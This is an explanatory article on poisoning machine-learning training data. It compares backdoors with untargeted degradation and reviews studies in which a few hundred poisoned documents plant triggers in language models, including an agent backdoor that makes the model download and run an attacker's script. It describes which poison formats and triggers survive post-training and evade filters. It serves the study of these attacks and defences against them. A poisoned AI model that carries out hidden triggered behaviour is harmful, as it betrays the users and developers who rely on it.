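# Training data poisoning: backdoors, general degradation, and how to detect each

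## What data poisoning is and the two aims it serves

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Some attackers want the model to work normally except on inputs they choose, while others want it to work badly for everyone. These two aims require different amounts of poisoned data and leave different traces, so a check that finds one kind of attack can miss the other.

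In 2006, researchers misled a program that generates signatures for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies this as the first known poisoning attack. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and attacks on image classifiers came later. Language models are also vulnerable, because developers train them on web text that almost anyone can write.

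### How a model learns, and what the attacker changes

Take a spam filter. Its developers collect messages, attach a label to each (spam or legitimate), and run a training algorithm that adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the task as a minimisation. Training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

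Σ L(F(xᵢ; θ), zᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples. Here xᵢ is an input, zᵢ its correct label, F(xᵢ; θ) the model's prediction, and L a loss function that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Afterwards the developers measure accuracy on a validation set of labelled messages they kept out of training.

Each training example contributes one term to the sum that training minimizes. The algorithm treats an attacker's terms like any others, so it fits the parameters to the poisoned examples along with the rest. The attacker can alter the inputs, the labels or both. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses the term "label flipping" for attacks that change only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to the inputs and the labels stay correct. This variant matters wherever somebody else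 labels the data. For instance, an attacker can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software decides whether to label it malicious.

Large language models are trained in stages, and an attacker could poison the data used in each. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of mostly public writing. Post-training then uses much smaller sets of model answers and human preferences to turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some publishers distribute a pretraining dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Post-training data often comes from many human contributors, any of whom could be hostile. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts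 pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and preference alignment as separate attack surfaces.

Many systems also retrain periodically to stay current. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email that organisation can therefore write some of its training data, and gets another chance at the next retraining. Cinà and colleagues cite the real case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn language from its users, which learned offensive statements from them.

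### The two aims, in one spam filter

Suppose a spammer wants his mail to get past a filter. He plants spam messages in the filter's training data, each containing the word "tamarind" and labeled "legitimate". The filter learns to treat the word as such a strong sign of legitimate mail that it outweighs everything else in a message. It then passes any message containing "tamarind" and handles all other mail as before. This is a backdoor, with the word as its trigger and letting the message through as its payload.

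A second attacker wants the office to stop using the filter. He sends spam full of ordinary words, and once the filter trains on it, those words start to count against legitimate mail. Errors spread across all incoming messages until the office switches the filter off. This attack, called untargeted degradation, has no trigger, and the attacker has nothing more to do once the filter has trained on his messages.

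The spammer with the backdoor must still put the trigger into every message he wants delivered. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker who can poison a dataset but cannot give text or images to the finished model gains little from a backdoor, unless he can count on other people to supply the trigger.

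The two attackers also need different labels. The second attacker needs only the spam label, and Nelson and colleagues assume that attack messages always enter the training set with it, which is realistic because they are spam. The backdoor in this example needs spam labelled as legitimate, so the spammer must find a person or mechanism that will mislabel it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes how one compromised member of a data collection team could slip in the few dozen examples its attack requires.

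The two aims also differ in how easily the attack is noticed. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer rejects any model whose validation accuracy falls below an agreed level, so an attacker planting a backdoor has a strong reason to keep ordinary performance high. An attacker who wants to degrade a model cannot hide the damage in the same way, because lower performance is the goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of poisoning as usually detectable from standard performance metrics, though they add that developers would rather prevent it during training than discover it in testing or use.

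Research on degradation came first. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, and found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it useless. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov calculated the most damaging point to add to the training set of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. In small tests on handwritten digits, a single such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor in 2017 with a street-sign classifier that misread stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Their attacker ran the whole training process, but Chen and colleagues showed the same year that an attacker could plant a backdoor with poisoned data alone, without access to the training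 process or knowledge of the model.

### Cases that are easy to misplace

Some poisoning targets one chosen input and uses no trigger. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client. He sends the client spam that mentions the rival's company name, products and employees. The client's spam filter trains on these messages and then blocks the real bid. The bid is an ordinary email that the contractor never alters, so he has to guess in advance which words it will contain. A search for hidden triggers would find nothing in this filter, and its accuracy on other mail could stay about the same.

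Such an attack stays hidden only while its target is small. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify one whole class 99% of the time. They expect a validation set to expose a failure of that size. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on targets larger than one email but smaller than an entire class. These attacks target subpopulations, such as all the records that share a few features.

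A backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish is also easy to mistake for degradation. The model answers normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then it produces nonsense. This is a backdoor because the attacker has decided which inputs fail, and a quality test on ordinary prompts would find nothing wrong. Cinà and colleagues classify attacks separately by which inputs they affect and which error they produce. Under this scheme, the gibberish backdoor targets specific inputs, and any useless output serves the attacker's purpose, while untargeted degradation affects inputs in general.

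Papers use the terms for these attacks inconsistently. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor "untargeted" if it merely makes the model wrong on triggered inputs, so the word describes the error. Zhao and colleagues use "untargeted" for attacks on a model's overall performance, and give "indiscriminate" and "availability" attack as synonyms. The meaning of "availability" has also changed. Nelson and colleagues used it to mean that legitimate mail gets blocked, which made the contractor's trick a targeted availability attack. NIST now classifies the same trick as an integrity violation.

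That scheme sorts attacks by the property of the system that the attacker wants to break. It classes untargeted degradation as availability poisoning (NISTAML.013). Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) and backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) are integrity violations, meaning that the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. Clean-label backdoors have a separate identifier, NISTAML.021. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "model poisoning" for attackers who tamper with the parameters directly rather than through the data. Their categories overlap in places. For example, they mention degenerate outputs on a trigger phrase, which is the gibberish case, under targeted poisoning rather than backdoors. Prompt injection is a different attack because it inserts instructions into the input of a model already in use without changing its parameters, whereas poisoning changes what the model learned.

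### Measuring an attack and a check

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training data. The same attack can look very different by each measure. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face recognition model by adding around 50 poisoned images to about 600,000 clean ones, a rate of roughly 0.008%. The rate also depends on the unit being counted. An email with a whole dictionary pasted into it is one message among thousands, but it may hold a large share of all the words in the training set.

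Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Chen and colleagues define it as the probability that the model gives a triggered input the label the attacker chose, and treat anything above 90% as high. For the spam filter, it makes sense to measure this rate by adding the trigger to spam that the filter would otherwise block. Legitimate mail that mentions tamarinds would get through anyway, so counting it would inflate the rate.

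The table compares three versions of the filter. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Error rate on spam containing "tamarind" |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 98% | 2% |
| Backdoored | 98% | 95% |
| Degraded | 85% | 15% |

The 95% is the backdoor's attack success rate. The degraded filter has no attack success rate because it has no trigger, and its 15% is its error rate on all mail. Someone who looks only at the clean accuracy column will notice the degraded filter at once but see no difference between the other two.

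A few triggered messages in the validation set barely change measured accuracy. If 3 messages out of 10,000 contain the word (again an invented figure) and the filter gets all 3 wrong, accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points, which nobody would investigate. Attackers choose rare triggers partly for this reason.

Judging a test for poison requires both its recall, the share of the poison it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean examples it flags by mistake. When little of the data is poisoned, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged examples are clean. On a dataset like that of Chen and colleagues, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 45 of the 50 poisoned images and about 6,000 clean ones. A reviewer would have to go through about 134 flagged images for every poisoned one. The 5 poisoned images left in the data would be as many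 as Chen and colleagues needed for a narrower version of their attack, in which the trigger is one particular input and close variants of it.

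## How a backdoor is planted and how few examples it takes

Chen and colleagues showed that a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Clean data almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned examples. For the same reason, adding more clean data does little to weaken the backdoor. This effect can be calculated exactly in a very small classifier.

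### The trigger's weight in a small classifier

Suppose the spam filter with the "tamarind" backdoor is a logistic regression, a classifier that gives every word a weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score s for the class "legitimate", then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means a 50% probability that a message is legitimate. The spammer's messages start at −3, a probability of 4.7%, so the filter blocks them.

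In training, each example changes each weight by

η × (z − p) × x

Here η is the learning rate, which scales every adjustment. The label z is 1 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam, and x is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 otherwise. For "tamarind", x is 0 in all the clean mail, so clean messages don't change its weight. A poisoned message has x = 1 and z = 1, so it raises the weight by η × (1 − p).

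Now freeze all the other weights and set the learning rate to 0.1. The first poisoned message adds 0.095 to the score of any spam containing the trigger. The additions shrink as p rises, and near a score of 0 each one is worth 0.05. If k is the number of poisoned steps, the score grows at the rate

ds/dk = 0.1 / (1 + e^s)

Integrating from −3 to 0 gives

k = 10 × (3 + 1 − e^(−3)) ≈ 39.5

After about 40 poisoned messages, the filter is as likely to pass the spam as to block it. That number is the same for a thousand clean messages or ten million, because the calculation doesn't depend on how many there are. Halving the learning rate raises the number of poisoned messages needed to about 79. At the original rate, a 90% chance of passing the spam takes about 140. The choice of word also matters, because any clean spam that contained "tamarind" would push the word's weight back down.

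Unlike this toy example, many real training algorithms use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step, including steps on clean messages. Suppose each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%. When the score is 0, the trigger's weight is 3, so it loses 0.0003 per clean step, while a poisoned message adds 0.05. If the poisoned messages are spread evenly and make up fewer than about one step in 170, decay cancels the gains from poisoning before the score reaches 0. So with enough decay, whether the backdoor is planted depends on the proportion of poisoned messages as well as their number.

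A neural network also has no weight reserved for the trigger. Each parameter affects many outputs, so training on clean examples can disturb a backdoor even when they do not contain the trigger. Finally, the toy model's training stops when the poisoned examples run out, whereas developers usually keep training a language model long afterwards. Only experiments can show how much these differences matter.

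### From a percentage to a count

Early experiments on pretraining measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained language models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. The researchers then applied two common kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The attacker had no control over either.

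The team tried four attacks:

- A denial-of-service backdoor made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. After post-training it worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. In models above 1 billion parameters it leaked more text than a handwritten extraction prompt got from clean models.
- A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It did not measurably survive post-training, although the trigger often still made the output degenerate.
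- The last biased the model's answers to chosen comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable. It needed no special string and affected anyone who asked.

For the denial-of-service attack, Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, and the backdoor still survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens. But all their models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poison or the absolute amount. The difference matters a lot for large models, because an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a trillion tokens must write a billion tokens, and more as the training data grows.

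In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

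The payload was again gibberish. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. They compared the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. None of the attacks with 100 documents succeeded. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, less than a twentieth of that share, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

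Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, posted charts of the backdoor forming during training. In the two largest models, the trigger had little effect until the models had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbed steeply. In the smallest model, the climb came later, after about 150 to 250. This fits the failure of the 100-document attacks, in which the poisoned documents ran out at about the point where the effect began in the larger models.

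### What the count depends on

Souly and colleagues ran further experiments, which took less compute, to find out what else affects the number of poisoned examples needed. They continued pretraining a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data containing a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the rate.

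The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. A batch is a group of examples that together produce one adjustment of the model's parameters. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data. In another test they used batches made up entirely of poison, and a strong backdoor appeared after 4 batches. With 1,024 examples to a batch, that was about 4,000 poisoned examples but only 4 adjustments. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one payload, with poison scattered thinly through the data, as a realistic attacker's would be.

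The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, with n as the size of the dataset and β as the poison count:

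attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The count grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so there is little reason to trust the exact form.

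They repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the dataset size. Reducing the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. The toy calculation also predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one.

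*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, finds that attacks in earlier work often succeeded with only tens of poisoned examples. A percentage limit is therefore falsely reassuring to someone inspecting a fine-tuning dataset. Even a 0.1% limit allows 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000.

### Whether later training removes it

Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text and found that the backdoor wore off slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been arranged in the batches, but they found no simple rule for it. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off one of the backdoors, but further clean training largely stopped this. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore be harder to find by accident.

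Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. The researchers also simulated alignment training by training the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's effect, and for Pythia the success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly discouraged the payload, and a developer who did not know that the payload was German text would have no reason to write them.

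Zhang and colleagues found that post-training on the opposite behavior did not always eliminate a backdoor. The backdoor for harmful compliance disappeared after post-training that included refusals of harmful requests, but the gibberish backdoor survived even though the same training included fluent answers to ordinary questions. They suggest that their models, which had read only about 5% of a full training corpus, may have been too weak to learn harmful compliance, the more complicated payload, in the first place. Backdoors did survive safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), but Hubinger and colleagues had planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

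In the 72-model study, Souly and colleagues did not put the models with 250 poisoned documents through realistic post-training, and they list whether the backdoor persists among the things still to be tested. Some later papers cite the study as though it had included this step.

### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous payload through post-training. The models were agents that answer requests by writing computer commands. The trigger was meant to make them write the payload, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

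The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of punctuation that ordinary text does not contain, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear in a user's own request on that company's machines, so the attacker would not have to supply anything after training.

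Hu and colleagues had the model answer each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the payload appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure gives much higher success rates than a single try. The table shows both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

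| Trigger | Model size | At least one hit in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Results differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary string, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-try measure. The 4-billion-parameter models varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

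Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary string, the 32-try figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training it averaged only 30.2% because, according to Hu and colleagues, the model could not yet follow the test's chat format. Testing only the base model could therefore underestimate a backdoor that becomes usable later.

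Ordinary quality tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Clean models never produced the payload. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a test set of ordinary command-line requests either. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples.

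The two triggers were tested with different kinds of request, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a machine, where running a remote script can be natural. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking files or processes, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. They also don't report testing the same setup requests with a neutral path in place of the trigger.

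The form of the poison strongly affected the success rate. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent reacts to the trigger, while others were technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the ordinary string at the largest size, the imitated conversations succeeded 3.2% of the time and the prose 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a learned "fact" intact.

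### Count, rate and frontier models

Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer poisoned documents, and the results do not clearly support either the idea that a backdoor takes a constant number of them or the idea that it takes a constant share of the training data. They trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, across the three sizes and both triggers, and none produced the payload after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% with a single try per prompt.

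With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models were trained on more text, so the poison rates were 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01%. The success rates should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents matters, and highest for the smallest model if the poison rate decides the outcome. The results fit neither pattern, but chance could explain much of the difference between them because each comes from a single training run. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model had success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

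The five failures with 250 documents do not refute Souly and colleagues' result, either. Souly and colleagues used gibberish, an easier payload than an exact command, and measured it before post-training. Their documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while those used by Hu and colleagues averaged about 200 (50,000 of them made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens). 250 of the shorter documents therefore contain about an eighth as many poisoned tokens as the earlier study used. The 2,500-document attack is closer in size, at about 500,000 tokens, and it left only a faint backdoor.

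The evidence for a near-constant number of poisoned documents is therefore good for simple payloads in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable at any time, are much larger and learn from trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues argue that such models should be easier to poison, since a bigger corpus gives the attacker more places to insert text while the number of documents required stays about the same. Anthropic is more cautious in its post, saying it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

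Whether size itself makes a model more vulnerable is also unsettled. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the prompt-repeating attack. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size at a poison rate of 0.1%, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, they trained all the models in that comparison on the same 100 billion tokens. When they gave larger models more data and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, the backdoor worked less well in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion one, though these were again single runs.

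A developer who has to decide now should plan for attacks that need only a small absolute number of poisoned documents, because wrongly assuming that they need more would do greater harm. Anthropic points out in its post that the harder part for an attacker is getting text into the training data, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. How hard it is to get text in depends on how developers collect their data and who can change it before they collect it.

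### What different triggers leave for a defender to see

A rare trigger string leaves the most evidence. It has to appear in both the poisoned examples and the input that activates the backdoor, so a defender can look for it in either place. A model also needs fewer poisoned examples to learn a rare trigger, as the toy filter shows. If an attacker picks a more common trigger to avoid attention, some clean examples will also contain it and counteract the poisoning.

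A trigger that is an ordinary string does not look odd. A developer cannot delete every file path that mentions a company without making an agent less useful. Testing the exact paths in the training data is not enough either, because in the experiment of Hu and colleagues the backdoor worked just as well on paths that had never appeared there. The payload may be easier to spot than the trigger. The payload in their experiment always used the same web address, and an address that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents would be suspicious.

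A backdoor's trigger can also be a topic, which needs no fixed wording. Souly and colleagues mention earlier backdoors that respond to discussion of events after the model's release. The biased product comparisons of Zhang and colleagues work in much the same way, since the subject of the question brings out the behaviour, although they classify that attack as having no trigger. Each poisoned document can look like an honest opinion, but a defender might notice an unusual number of documents about one subject that all lean the same way.

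A trigger can also be a writing style, such as a particular sentence structure. Searching for repeated words would not find it, because the words can differ in every example. Souly and colleagues note that such a backdoor could target a social group whose members write in a similar way. Those people would then trigger it without knowing.

The payload can also make a poisoned document detectable. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for improbable text might catch gibberish, and that filters for toxic language might catch some examples of harmful compliance. They think prompt repetition and biased comparisons would pass most filters because the documents are plain English. The technical prose in the agent experiment is also harder to filter out because it contains no chat formatting.

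Clean-label poison removes another clue, because its labels are correct. In the spam example, the attacker would add "tamarind" to messages that really are legitimate. This takes many more messages if the toy filter already classifies them well, because each one then hardly changes any weight. With messages that start at a score of 3, raising the trigger's weight to 3 takes about 3,900, compared with about 40 in the original attack. With messages that start at a score of 0, which are hard for the filter to classify, it takes about 220. A defender who reviews correctly labelled data should therefore look most closely at the examples the model classifies least confidently.

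Pretraining text usually has no labels to check, but poison can be indirect there too. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and others, who used an optimisation procedure to teach a model a response to a particular prompt that never appeared in its training data, so even a defender who knew the prompt and searched the whole corpus would not find it.

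## How untargeted degradation works and why it takes more

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to change its answers to ordinary inputs. Clean training data contains many examples of these inputs with the right answers, and training on them counteracts the poison. Poison therefore has to make up a large share of the training examples of the kind the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so there is little to counteract the poison, and a roughly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough even as the dataset grows.

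### How clean examples push back

Suppose some training messages are so alike that a model has to give them all the same prediction, f. They are all legitimate and carry the label +1. An attacker changes the label to −1, for spam, on a share ε of them. A model trained by least squares picks the f that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

(1 − ε)(f − 1)² + ε(f + 1)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

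f = 1 − 2ε

Without poison the prediction is 1. With 10% of the labels flipped it is 0.8, and with 40% it is 0.2, which is still positive, so the model classifies the messages as legitimate. The prediction becomes negative only when the attacker flips more than half the labels. An attacker who can add messages but not relabel existing ones has to add more than there are clean ones, which means over 10 million for a dataset with 10 million clean messages.

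Random label errors do even less damage. In a task with ten classes, if the wrong labels are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, the right label stays the most common one until 90% of the labels are wrong.

The attack is easier where similar examples in the clean data already have different labels. If 60% of a group of similar messages are labeled legitimate and 40% spam, flipping a tenth of all the labels from legitimate to spam produces a tie. A small amount of poison therefore causes a model to fail first on cases where its predictions were already uncertain, and its overall accuracy falls by only a few points.

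The attack on SpamBayes, in which 1% of the messages made the filter useless, looks like a counterexample. It worked because the filter learns about each word separately. As Nelson and colleagues explain, SpamBayes starts from a score for every word, which can be written as

score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Their experiment began with 5,000 messages of each kind. Take a word that appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones (invented figures). Its score is 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages, each containing a whole dictionary. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. Of the 156 messages that contain the word, 65% are poison. The same thing happens to tens of thousands of other words at once,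 although a word that appears in most mail hardly moves, because thousands of clean messages contain it.

One version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When attack messages made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At only 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original dataset, or about 86% of all the words in the training data.

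The dictionary also raised the scores of real spam, so Nelson and colleagues tried to counter the attack by resetting the filter's thresholds using the poisoned data. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all the spam as "unsure", even with 1% poison.

### A few extreme points

A flipped label can only be wrong by a fixed amount. An attacker who can choose numbers freely has another option, which is to make a few examples extreme. Suppose the clean values of some measurement average 0, and the attacker places a share ε of the data at distance D from them. The average becomes

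(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D = εD

If 1% of the data is poison at a distance of 10, the average moves by 0.1. At a distance of 10,000, it moves by 100. Even a single point can do any amount of damage if it is far enough away. But if the defender discards everything beyond a distance of 10, the same 1% can move the average by at most 0.1. The label-flip result follows the same formula. Changing a label from +1 to −1 moves it a distance of 2, so changing a fraction ε of the labels this way moves the average label by 2ε.

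Biggio and colleagues used this kind of leverage in their attack with a single added image. They copied a handwritten digit, gave it the label of the other digit, and changed its pixels in small steps in whichever direction raised the error most. Before these changes, the mislabelled copy did much less damage. For the type of classifier they used, the error had no upper limit as the image moved further from the real data, so they had to set a limit themselves. The small training set also contributed to the result, since one image added to 100 is about 1% of the data. They assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic.

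Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the idea of a cap into a limit on what any attacker could achieve. Their defender first discards outliers and then trains on what remains. Call a point admissible if it would survive this filter. For n clean examples and εn poisoned ones, the limit is

loss of the trained model on clean data ≤ clean loss of any other model + ε × that model's worst loss on an admissible point

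A good model's total loss is its average loss on the clean data plus its loss on the poison, which is at most ε times the worst admissible case. Training picks the model with the lowest total, so the trained model's total cannot be higher than the good model's. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed the good model's total either.

Suppose a good model has a clean loss of 0.05 and a worst admissible loss of 2 (invented figures). Then 3% poison can raise the clean loss to 0.11 at most. The loss function in the experiments assigns every mistake a loss of at least 1, so the error rate could not exceed 11%. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that test data resembles training data and that the filter keeps important clean examples. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a neural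 network.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that removed points far from the centre of their class. They gave it the true centres, which no real defender has. On two image tasks, distinguishing the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, adding 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though every added review had passed the filter. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. Such a large vocabulary gives an attacker many ways to stay within the permitted distance and still mislead the classifier.

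A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. With centres estimated this way, the digits were still safe at up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error on them from 1% to 40%. The poisoned points shifted the estimated centre, which changed what the filter let through. A cap on distance is therefore only as reliable as the centre it is measured from, so a defender should take that centre from trusted data where possible.

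*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to get past filters of this kind. In one, the attacker first chooses bad parameters for the model, then looks for poisoned data that would produce them. All three attacks evaded a broad range of filters and significantly raised the error on the IMDB reviews and on a spam dataset, so a filter that stops known attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

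### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks turned out to be harder to degrade than the simple classifiers in these experiments. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated the attack as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender then trains on the result. The attacker has to predict how each change to the poison will alter the trained model, which takes a lot of computation. To save time, the researchers trained a second network to produce thousands of poisoned images at once. The images kept their correct labels, and those aimed at neural networks looked much like the originals.

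The experiments used the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with added poison equal to 3% of the training set. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Fall with flipped labels | Fall with crafted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
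| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

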